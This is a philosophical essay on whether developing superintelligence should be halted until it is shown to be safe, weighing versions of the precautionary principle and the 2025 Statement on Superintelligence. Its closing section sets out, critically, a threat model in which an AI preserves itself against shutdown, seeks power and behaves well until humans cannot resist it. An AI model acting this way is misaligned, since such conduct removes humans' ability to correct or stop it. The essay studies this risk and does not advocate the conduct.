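# Should the Development of Superintelligence by Deep Learning Be Halted in the Ideal Case? The Precautionary Argument

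## The question and the argument in outline

Superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies say they aim to build one, and they are pursuing it through deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots and AI agents. Proponents of the precautionary argument say these companies should stop, because nobody should build superintelligence by deep learning until its developers have shown that it is safe. They often compare AI with bridges and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them. The question here is whether a halt would be right if everyone complied, not whether one could work in practice among competing companies and states.

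### Superintelligence and deep learning

Definitions of superintelligence differ. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's announcement of the statement, has "most" instead of "essentially all". Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, focus more on which tasks count. Writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with extinction risk from AI, they use the term for systems that substantially surpass humanity in every strategically relevant activity. Breadth matters because the worry is about a system that people could not outmanoeuvre in any field. A program that proves theorems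 better than any mathematician is not superintelligent if it is mediocre at persuasion or long-range planning.

A deep learning system is a network of simple computing units, arranged in layers and joined by connections, each of which carries a number. Developers choose the layout, collect data and fix a measure of performance. A program then runs the network on some examples, measures how far the output falls short, calculates which small change to each number would reduce the shortfall, makes those changes and moves on to more examples. After a vast number of rounds, the network performs well, and no person has chosen the values of its billions of numbers. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), three of the method's pioneers, say the key point is that the layers of features inside a network "are not designed by human engineers" but found in the data by the learning procedure.

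This is why researchers call such networks "grown". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay from April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, takes the word from his colleague Chris Olah and compares training to raising a plant. The gardener picks the species and supplies water, light and a trellis, but cannot predict the plant's exact shape or easily explain it afterwards. Amodei writes that a food delivery app lets customers leave a tip because a programmer wrote that function, whereas the makers of an AI system that summarises a financial document cannot say precisely why it chose one word over another. He adds that people understand many things, such as economies, in principle but not in detail, and can sometimes control them. A grown system is therefore not necessarily dangerous, but its makers have no blueprint to check.

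### A pause, a conditional prohibition and a ban

Calls to stop AI development differ in what would end the stop. A timed pause ends on a set date, regardless of what people have learned by then. A conditional prohibition ends when stated conditions are met, which might take two years or a century. A permanent ban has no planned end. For example, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that a bill put forward in the US Congress in September 2026 would "permanently prohibit" superintelligence.

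The precautionary argument supports only a conditional halt. Its proponents object that nobody has shown superintelligence to be safe. The passage of six months would not meet that objection. A convincing demonstration of safety would fully meet it, so the argument gives no ground for a permanent ban. From here on, "halt" means a ban on developing superintelligence that lasts until stated conditions hold and does not apply to ordinary AI tools.

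The clearest published version is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. In its one sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that should not be lifted until there is "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably".

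The signatories are an unusual mix. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both among the founders of deep learning, and Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher. Other signatories are Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak; the retired admiral Mike Mullen; and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute also counted eight Nobel laureates, as well as researchers employed at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The total number of signatories is less clear, since the institute's list of open letters has shown 134,015 names and the Statement's own site 71,390.

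Russell denied that the proposal was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, but the wording does not specify how broad the consensus must be or how safe is safe enough, and the signatories disagree on the second point. Bengio, quoted in Hardin, wants scientists to find designs that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people". In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi (the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, also a signatory) asks for a very low risk, "Not zero, but far lower than it is now". A regulator applying Bengio's test might never lift the prohibition, whereas Mowshowitz's test resembles what people accept for other hazardous technologies.

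The second condition, public buy-in, is about consent. The precautionary argument gives no reason to forbid a system that is safe but unwanted, so anyone who insists on buy-in needs a further argument about who gets to decide. One reader replied to Mowshowitz that no technology from fire to the cellphone had the public's approval in advance, which is an objection to this condition but has little bearing on the first. The institute commissioned a poll of Americans in which 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current state of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed from the second figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not support that claim, because a person can dislike unregulated development, or have no view on it, without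 opposing the goal of building superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute's better-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The 2025 Statement sets its threshold at superintelligence rather than at a product already on the market, and it gives no date.

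### The ideal case

The 2023 letter received more than 30,000 signatures but did not bring about a pause. Six months later Tegmark, who had organised it, told The Guardian (2023) that technology executives were locked in a "race to the bottom". An executive in such a race can believe that everyone ought to stop and still carry on, because stopping alone would change little. Political philosophers have a standard way of distinguishing the question of whether everyone ought to stop from the question of what to do when others will not.

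The idea of an ideal case comes from John Rawls (1921–2002), an American philosopher of justice, who did most of his work in what he called ideal theory. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, gives the theory's two assumptions: all the relevant people comply with what justice demands of them, and natural and historical conditions are good enough for a society to achieve justice. Without the first assumption, the subject becomes partial compliance, or what people owe when others do not do their part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* gives crime within a society and aggressive war between societies as examples of what full compliance excludes. Rawls argued that ideal theory should come first because, without an account of what full compliance requires, there is no systematic way to think about failures to comply.

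The ideal case applies the first of these assumptions to AI by supposing that every developer and every state would comply with a halt. Nothing else changes. People know no more about AI than they do now, the science is just as hard, and patients who might have gained from a faster cure are just as ill.

Some of the most common objections to a halt do not apply in the ideal case. By supposition, no one runs a secret project, so cheating is not a concern. The fear of rival states does not apply either. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", alongside a boast about the American lead over China. That is a reason to hurry only while the rival is also developing superintelligence. Worries about enforcement are also removed. Dean Ball, a policy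 analyst who had worked on AI in the Trump White House, objected to the 2025 Statement on the grounds that only global coordination could stop superintelligence, and that such coordination would itself be dangerous. Mowshowitz reports the fear as being of a "global organization with essentially unchecked power". If everyone complies willingly, nobody has to create that organisation.

Other objections still apply if everyone complies. A halt would delay whatever good superintelligence would have done, and no developer would provide those benefits sooner. It may also slow safety research, if researchers learn how to make advanced systems safe partly by building and studying them. And full compliance gives no reassurance to anyone who doubts the danger, because if the danger is imaginary, everyone would be halting by mistake.

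An answer for the ideal case also does not automatically apply to the real one. In an example from Valentini, Jason knows that the authorities are about to jail an activist unjustly, and that a large enough protest would free him, but no one else will come. She writes that it is "not obvious" that Jason still ought to protest, since he would achieve nothing and make enemies. A company considering whether to stop alone may be in Jason's position, unless its example would lead others to stop. A sound argument for a general halt therefore does not settle whether that company has a duty to stop.

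### The premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Superintelligence built by present methods credibly threatens an irreversible catastrophe.
2. Those who would impose such a risk on others must first show that it is tolerably small.
3. Nobody can now show this for superintelligence built by deep learning.
4. Waiting does not cost more than it saves.

Therefore, given full compliance, the development of superintelligence should halt until someone shows that it is safe.

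**Premise 1** is weaker than the best-known warnings because it requires only a credible threat of catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in a 2025 book that humans lose control by default if anyone builds superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Proponents of the precautionary argument mostly have loss of control in mind as the catastrophe. Humans could then no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against human interests, perhaps because training gave those systems goals nobody intended. The catastrophe has to be irreversible because engineers ordinarily learn from failures, and after this one there might be no second attempt.

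Company leaders grant much of this. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). His warning does not establish how likely the disaster is, but he can't easily call the danger fanciful after giving it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI when the Statement came out, is among those who resist the premise. He did not expect even human-level AI any time soon, which is a doubt about timing more than about danger. Mowshowitz points out that on this view a halt should do almost no harm for years, since nobody would be close enough to the limit for it to restrict them.

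**Premise 2**, the moral premise, places the burden of proof on the builders, so the project waits if they can't supply the evidence. Its supporters usually argue that other industries already work this way, and much of their case depends on that comparison. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who wants superintelligence banned, complained to reporters that letting AI firms set their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

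Ball rejects this premise. He wrote that he would have kept quiet about a statement that said "we shouldn't do this ever", but he objected to the "until proven safe" clause because he could not see how existing research would proceed under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, because he had supposed the clause was there to win over people like Ball. But Ball's objection has merit, because a flat prohibition on a distant goal leaves today's laboratories mostly alone, while a duty to prove safety gives someone a reason to inspect each step toward that goal and ask for proof.

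**Premise 3** is a claim about the present state of knowledge, and its main support is the opacity of grown systems. Developers can test how a system behaves, but Amodei compares looking for deceit this way to asking a man whether he is a terrorist, since the answer may be informative but shouldn't be relied on. Optimists mainly challenge the word "now". Amodei would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years of 2025 researchers will have a dependable way to diagnose problems inside even very advanced models. This position grants the premise for now but expects it to stop being true. Until then, the premise is harder to defend if premise 2 sets a loose standard for "tolerably small", because it is easier to claim that some developer has already met a loose standard.

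**Premise 4** is meant to answer the objection that refusing a risky project can be worse than accepting it. For example, a surgeon who cannot show that an operation is safe may still be right to operate if the patient will otherwise die. The White House rejects Premise 4 most plainly. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same Security Council meeting that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", and urged allies to share in the benefits.

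The benefits lost to a halt depend largely on how long it lasts and what it covers. Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, think the necessary research could take decades, and they count slower benefits among the drawbacks. Their version would stop the development and deployment of frontier AI systems generally, meaning the most advanced ones at any given time. The 2025 Statement would not restrict AI tools for medicine and science. Under this narrower halt, the only benefits lost would be those that superintelligence could deliver and lesser systems could not, and nobody knows how large those are.

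## What the precautionary principle says, and which version survives criticism

Premise 2 requires builders to show that a grave risk is tolerably small before they impose it on others. It is one form of the precautionary principle, a family of rules calling for protective action against grave harm before the harm is scientifically certain. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), traces the idea to German environmental policy of the 1970s and reports variations on it in at least fourteen international documents. Past failures gave the principle much of its appeal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded early warnings, such as those about asbestos and lung disease, because nobody had proved the link, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. Some versions of the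 principle are too weak to support a halt, and others are so strict that no policy could satisfy them.

### The Rio and Wingspread versions

One of the most quoted versions is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The states at Rio agreed that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify delaying cost-effective steps to protect the environment. This rules out only one excuse for inaction, so a government that ignores a danger because it has more urgent things to do has not broken the rule. The philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, note that people who take no precautions at all still comply, as long as they do not defend themselves by citing scientific uncertainty.

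Sunstein calls such weak versions a truism, though a useful one, since some people do demand certainty. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until "we are sure" it is a problem. The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the weak version more credit, interpreting it as a rule about which decision rules to use, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so officials who lack them and will use no other method end up doing nothing. Under the weak version, they should find another method. It is therefore a good answer to anyone who wants proof that superintelligence is dangerous before governments act, but it gives no reason to prefer a halt to other measures, such as a research programme.

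In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and went much further than the Rio text. Their statement, which appears in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if science has not fully established cause and effect. It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It omits the Rio text's two limits, to serious or irreversible damage and to cost-effective measures. The participants also wanted decisions to be open and democratic and to include the people affected, much as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence asks for public buy-in.

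An even stronger version comes from the law professor Richard Stewart, whose classification Sunstein reproduces. Under Stewart's "prohibitory" principle, regulators ban any activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". A halt on superintelligence would be a ban of this kind. Stewart's milder versions would let the activity continue and require only a margin of safety or the best available safety technology.

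### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson, as summarised by Turner and Hartzell, found that these different versions share a common structure. Every version has a damage condition, which specifies the harm; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and that harm; and a remedy. Changing any of these produces a different principle.

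| Version | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Short of full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures, without delay on grounds of uncertainty |
| Wingspread statement | Any harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Unspecified precautions, with the burden of proof on the proponent |
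| Stewart's prohibitory version | Substantial harm | Uncertain potential for harm | A ban until supporters show no appreciable risk |
| Argument for a halt | Irreversible catastrophe | Credible threat | A halt until developers show that the system is safe |

Turner and Hartzell doubt that anyone can specify the principle's three parts precisely and keep it plausible. Their main objection concerns the knowledge condition. If the slightest hint of harm is enough, the principle applies to every risky activity, but if regulators must first have solid evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. Defenders of a "credible threat" standard, which falls between the two, have to specify how much evidence it requires.

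Turner and Hartzell also complain that "precautionary measure" can mean at least four things: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, or repairing it afterwards. This ambiguity matters less for superintelligence than for pesticides. Nobody can repair an irreversible catastrophe, so the choice is mainly between abstaining and making the catastrophe less likely. AI companies that do safety research alongside development would say they already do the latter. But a preventive measure works only if its designers understand what they are preventing, and Turner and Hartzell point out that people lack this understanding in the cases the principle covers. Abstaining works without it, because a system that nobody builds cannot cause harm.

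### Pascal's wager, paralysis and incoherence

Manson himself argued against a version he named the catastrophe principle, which requires precautions against any catastrophe that is merely possible. He compared it with the wager of Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician who argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The standard reply is that other gods are possible too. In Turner and Hartzell's retelling, for all anyone knows, God rewards people who follow the evidence and punishes those who believe out of fear. Similarly, a precaution could always lead to catastrophe itself. Superintelligence might destroy humanity, but a halt might deprive humanity of the one tool that could have stopped some later plague. Because mere possibilities like these support both courses equally, an argument for a halt needs a stronger basis, which is why premise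 1 requires a credible threat.

Sunstein makes a broader criticism. He takes the strong principle to demand regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment that has some minimal scientific plausibility, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that this principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries such a risk. Slow approval protects patients from badly tested drugs but also keeps good drugs from people who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can be so expensive that local water companies close, and their customers then dig private wells with even more arsenic in them. Spending alone may cause deaths by making people poorer; Sunstein mentions, without endorsing it, an estimate of one death for every $15 million. He argues that people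 think the principle guides them because they look at only some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they tend to trust nature and the status quo.

The same objection applies to halting superintelligence, because a halt might prolong diseases that the technology would have cured. The ideal case removes only the substitute risk that a less careful rival builds the system instead.

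The usual reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the economist Alan Randall, is that Sunstein's argument assumes that any risk at all triggers the principle and that the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and historically the two risks have often been far from equal. Steel examined cases that critics cite as excessive precaution and found that often there was no regulation, or only a slight one, such as the warning label on American products containing saccharin. The law professor Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, also argues that shifting the burden of proof makes it clear to firms that they should research the dangers of their products.

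This reply refutes the claim that a precautionary rule must be paralysing, but it gives less support to a halt on superintelligence. Halting what may be the most valuable technology ever proposed is a much bigger precaution than requiring a warning label, and Steel's history contains nothing of that size. Supporters of a halt still have to show that the two sides are unequal here.

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that every serious formulation of the principle is logically inconsistent with reasonable conditions on rational choice. One of them, the Archimedean condition, requires roughly that some change in the chance of disaster can always offset a change in the odds of ordinary outcomes. Someone who puts avoiding disaster ahead of everything else would reject any such exchange. Thomas Boyer-Kassem replies in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that the condition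 is doubtful if some outcomes have no common measure of value, and that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty is not general enough. Randall objects that Peterson assumes a decision-maker who can list every outcome, rank them all and compare their likelihoods, while the principle is meant for people who can't.

These replies are fair, but Peterson's argument still counts against the most absolute versions. For example, a rule he proposed in 2003, also described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome that is bad enough by some fixed standard. If human extinction meets that standard, the rule excludes building superintelligence. It also excludes a halt, because a world without superintelligence has some chance of extinction too, so no option remains. A precautionary principle therefore needs a way to compare dangers as well as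 a threshold for which ones count.

### Gardiner's restriction

Stephen Gardiner's revised version of the principle starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) quotes his example, in which option A leads to either gaining $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either gaining $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. If the chooser has no idea how likely being shot is, B is the sensible choice. Maximin requires only a ranking of outcomes, so it is attractive when probabilities are unknown.

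As a general rule it is far too timid. Suppose that one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, depending on how things turn out. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore restricted the rule, using conditions that John Rawls had set out in his theory of justice:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
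2. The chooser cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that the chooser cannot accept.

He added that the threats must be realistic, which rules out Pascal's wager. His everyday example is buying fire insurance. A fire would ruin the household, and the owner gives up little by paying the small premium.

Economists have long complained that maximin makes sense only for someone infinitely averse to risk. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes the chooser knows the probabilities and ignores them, whereas Gardiner's rule is for choosers who don't know them. Some economists reply that such choosers do not exist, because every decision reveals an implicit probability. Sunstein responds that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make, but nobody thinks the dogs therefore know the real odds.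 He agrees that people are rarely completely ignorant of the probabilities. More often they can set rough limits, for example that the chance of a danger is between 1% and 5%.

Another objection is that the restricted rule may be trivial. People should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. The difficult cases are those in which avoiding it requires a large sacrifice, and the second condition excludes them.

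Sunstein's own proposal applies to some of those expensive cases. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) defends precautions against worst-case scenarios on three grounds. First, people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe. Second, politicians put off precautions whose costs fall now and whose benefits come much later. Third, probabilities may be unavailable. The first ground does not depend on maximin, since a 1% chance of losing everything is a very large expected loss. By 2024 Sunstein had added a rough test that works without probabilities, which is to consider how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what one gives up by avoiding it.

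### Consistency, proportionality and ruin

Steel addresses paralysis by requiring every version of the principle to be consistent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a precaution fails this test if the version that recommends it would also recommend against it when applied to the precaution itself. Among the precautions that pass, the decision-maker picks the least burdensome. Steel first fixes a safety target, then chooses the least demanding knowledge condition that keeps the advice consistent.

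If the harm is extinction and the knowledge condition is bare possibility, a halt fails the test for the reason Manson gave. If a threat instead counts only when scientists can describe a plausible route to it, superintelligence qualifies if premise 1 is true. A halt would also count as a threat if its critics could describe an equally plausible route from the absence of superintelligence to extinction, such as an engineered pandemic that no lesser system could contain. This would be hard to do, especially if ordinary AI tools for medicine and biology remain available. The rule about cost also favours halting only superintelligence over the wider stop on frontier AI that Barnett and Scher propose, provided that the narrower halt removes the danger just as well.

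The essayist and former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors also defended precaution in 2014, writing about genetically modified crops. In a passage that Sunstein quotes, they argue that "A lack of observations of explicit harm does not show absence of hidden risks", and that the failure of existing models to predict a harm does not justify exposing an entire system to it. Taleb is most concerned about ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery.

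Simple arithmetic shows why ruin is special. Suppose an activity carries the same independent probability p of ruin every year. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n years in a row is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin at some point is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A 1% risk of ruin each year adds up to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 years, so an annual risk that looks acceptable can make ruin probable in the long run. Even at 0.1% a year, the risk over 100 years is about 10%. Later gains can make up for an ordinary loss but not for ruin, because nobody would be left to benefit from them.

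How well the sum fits superintelligence depends on when the danger comes. If nearly all of it comes from the first system to escape control, the risk is taken only once and the total is p. If developers become better at control, p falls. A risk that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to just under 2%, however long it continues. The 63% applies only if the risk never falls, which might happen if companies keep releasing more capable systems that they understand no better than the last.

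The sum also applies to a world that halts, because that world faces its own risks of ruin. To use invented figures, if these risks came to 0.1% a year and superintelligence would end them if it went well, a 50-year halt would carry about a 5% risk of ruin from these other causes. The halt would lower the total risk if it cut the risk from superintelligence from 20% to 5%, but would raise the total if it cut that risk only from 3% to 1%. The case for a halt therefore depends on how much it would lower the total risk, and not on the severity of ruin alone.

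### Gardiner's conditions applied to superintelligence

Gardiner's rule requires that the probabilities be unreliable. For superintelligence this condition is mostly met, though people may be able to set rough limits. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and says he sees no basis for an answer. There is no record of past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect humans to lose control by default, don't need a rule for missing probabilities, because on their view the expected loss already justifies a halt. The rule is more useful to someone who has heard both them and their critics and can't tell who is right.

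**Unacceptable outcomes.** Extinction is unacceptable, and nearly everyone would say the same of a permanent loss of control. But Rawls also required that the minimum guaranteed by the cautious choice be acceptable. Under a narrow halt, that minimum is roughly the present world with steadily improving ordinary AI. Most people would accept this, though someone dying of a disease that only superintelligence could cure might not.

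**Little care for gains above the minimum.** The argument meets most resistance on this condition. For climate change, Gardiner could say that cutting emissions would be expensive but manageable, though Sunstein doubts even that. On AI, Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". People who expect superintelligence to end most disease and poverty care a lot about that prospect. Advocates of the halt cannot dismiss these expectations as hype, because a system powerful enough to take control of the world would probably also be powerful enough to do a great deal of good.

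The economist Jonathan Aldred offers a way to keep the condition. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reads it as a claim that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction is perhaps the best candidate. But if no gain can outweigh a credible risk of extinction, then even a one-in-a-billion risk is unacceptable, and developers could never satisfy premise 2 by showing that the risk is tolerably small. Aldred's reading therefore leads to a permanent ban, which the precautionary argument does not support.

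The philosopher Catriona McKinnon's argument about climate change avoids the second condition by comparing the two possible mistakes. Taking unnecessary precautions wastes money, while failing to take necessary ones may leave people's descendants a planet on which survival is barely possible. She argues that justice requires putting the worst-off first, including those not yet born, and that the second mistake leaves the worst-off in a far worse position. For superintelligence, the two mistakes would be an unnecessary delay and a loss of control. Her argument transfers fairly well, but an unnecessary halt would do more than waste money, because some of the worst-off people alive today are sick and would lose years of life to the delay.

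A better defence of the halt is that it is conditional, so it postpones the gains, whereas loss of control would destroy them for good along with everything else. A related rule, minimax regret, takes account of this difference. Under this rule, one chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between what one got and the best one could have got in the same circumstances. Let B be the benefit lost through an unnecessary halt, and C the loss if developers build a system that escapes control. The largest regret is B from halting and C from building, so minimax regret favours a halt if C is greater than B, whereas maximin favours one however large B is. If a halt merely delays superintelligence, B is the value of some years or decades of its benefits, and C is the value of the whole human future. If the halt never ends, B becomes enormous as well.

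C is therefore probably much larger than B for humanity over the long run. For a 70-year-old with cancer, the two are about equal, because either mistake may take away the rest of that person's life. Gardiner's condition depends on what "the chooser" cares about, and a society making this choice contains both points of view. The size of B is a question for the discussion of what people lose by waiting.

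Gardiner's version therefore survives criticism but does not clearly cover superintelligence, because his second condition is not met as he worded it. A less absolute rule does cover it: where a threat of irreversible catastrophe is credible but estimates of its probability are unreliable, people should take the precaution that removes the threat with the least loss, even if that loss is large, as long as the precaution creates no comparable threat and the loss is clearly smaller than the catastrophe would cause. This rule incorporates Sunstein's two questions and Steel's consistency test. The halt's supporters have more to prove under it than under the slogan "better safe than sorry", because they have to defend premises 1 and 4 separately.

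### What scholars conclude about AI

Few scholars who apply the principle to AI call for a halt. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, the philosopher Klotz (2026) argues from evolution that the survival value of general intelligence is unproven. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years without it, whereas *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old and already faces dangers of its own making. Klotz infers that this uncertainty imposes a "duty of caution" on anyone who would build general intelligence into a machine, but he does not ask for AI research to be abandoned.

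The comparison is weaker than it looks, because it sets one young species against lineages that have survived while many others died out. It also does little to explain how a machine would cause harm, which the knowledge condition requires. But Klotz locates the danger in general intelligence itself. If he were right, even a well-aligned system would be dangerous, and proof of alignment would not be enough to end a halt.

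Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. Precaution's status as a general principle is open to dispute. When Sunstein surveyed the field in 2003, lawyers disagreed about whether the principle had become binding, and an American official had compared a universal version of it to a unicorn. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal contours are still debated.

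Druzin and colleagues also need a stronger account of the threat. They say that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero", but so is the risk from almost anything, and Manson's objection to the catastrophe principle applies to an argument that rests on this alone. Even if their argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate. Like the Rio states, they hold that uncertainty cannot excuse inaction, and a state could meet that duty with licensing or compulsory testing.

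Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, comes closer to supporting strong measures. He thinks they are reasonable when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to "wait and learn", and he names AI as an example. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes, "well, so be it". This is surprising because a page earlier he writes that maximin makes most sense when the options do not differ hugely in their gains and the precaution does not cost a great deal, a test that AI fails by his own account. To reconcile these positions, he offers little beyond a judgement that no formula can settle and the remark that precautions help people sleep at night.

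Option value, an idea the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced in 1974, provides a better argument for a halt. When a decision-maker expects to learn more later and one choice is irreversible, the reversible choice has extra value because it keeps the other open. The standard example is a rainforest, which people can leave standing now and still cut down next year, but cannot restore once they have cut it down. Likewise, a society that halts can still build superintelligence later, but one that builds it and loses control cannot undo the decision. The extra value depends on people learning something during the halt, and would shrink if they could learn how to control advanced systems only by building them.

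## Whether the danger is credible enough to call for precaution

Premise 1 requires a credible threat of irreversible catastrophe. For the knowledge condition to work, "credible" must mean more than imaginable but less than proven. It is reasonable to call a threat credible if someone can describe how the harm would happen, well-informed people give it a real probability, and nobody has decisively refuted it. For example, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The threat was credible until their calculations showed that the reaction would die out.

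### From training to loss of control

*The Problem*, a 2025 essay by Rob Bensinger and colleagues for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives one of the fullest descriptions of how superintelligence could lead to catastrophe. It starts from how developers train deep learning systems. Training changes the numbers in a network until its output scores well, and the score depends only on behaviour. Developers have no way to write a chosen goal into the network or to verify which goal it has acquired. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat its keeper. The tiger learns that certain actions bring the whip, but it does not come to care whether the keeper lives.

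MIRI points to human evolution to show that a goal can diverge from the training target. Natural selection favoured whatever passed on genes, but it gave humans a taste for sugar and fat, among other things, rather than the goal of passing on genes. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Researchers call the problem of choosing the right goal "outer alignment" and the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system "inner alignment". MIRI considers inner alignment more basic.

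The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for a simple target can fail to produce a matching goal, but it does not show how often this would happen in AI. MIRI concedes that deep learning is much less random than natural selection. Developers can also notice bad results and retrain the system, which evolution could not do. MIRI answers that many of the failures that matter for superintelligence do not appear in weaker systems, so developers would first encounter them in a system that is already dangerous.

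The next step in the argument is that a system with a long-term goal would tend to seek power. MIRI expects a superintelligence to pursue goals persistently because long projects in an unpredictable world require persistence, and because companies are trying to build systems that can carry out such projects. This does not require feelings. The chess program Stockfish has none, yet it adapts its play to whatever its opponent does in order to win. Almost any long-term goal is harder to achieve if the system is shut down or given a different goal, and easier to achieve with money, computers and influence. For example, a system whose goal is to maximise a company's profits over ten years will fail if someone switches it off in the second year, so preventing this is part of a good plan. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate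 steps.

Stockfish, however, does not resist being switched off. It chooses only among chess moves, and no chess move affects the power supply. The argument therefore applies only to a system that can reason about its own off switch and whose goals extend far enough into the future for being switched off to matter. A superintelligence would meet the first condition by definition. The second is less certain, since developers might build systems whose goals end with the task at hand. But commercial demand is high for systems that can run long projects, so it would be unwise to count on developers limiting goals in this way.

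The last step is that humans could not stop such a system. MIRI compares it, at a minimum, to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do, or about two centuries of thought a week. MIRI admits that physical experiments would slow them down. A system with this ability and the wrong goals would do best to behave well until humans could no longer resist. Its developers could therefore learn little from its good behavior, and they would have no second attempt.

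MIRI also predicts extinction, because a system indifferent to people would use the land, energy and materials they depend on, much as builders clear crabgrass from a construction site. Some economists' reasoning suggests otherwise, because under the law of comparative advantage even a superior party gains by trading with a weaker one. MIRI replies that people did not keep trading with horses after they had cars. Premise 1 does not depend on who is right, because a permanent loss of control would be an irreversible catastrophe even if the systems left most people alive.

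MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not intervene. They reason that most possible goals would be bad for humans, but this argument does not justify so high a number, because training does not draw goals at random. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) includes this objection in a long list of sceptical arguments. Developers train systems on human writing and reward helpful conduct, which presumably makes bad goals less likely, though by an unknown amount.

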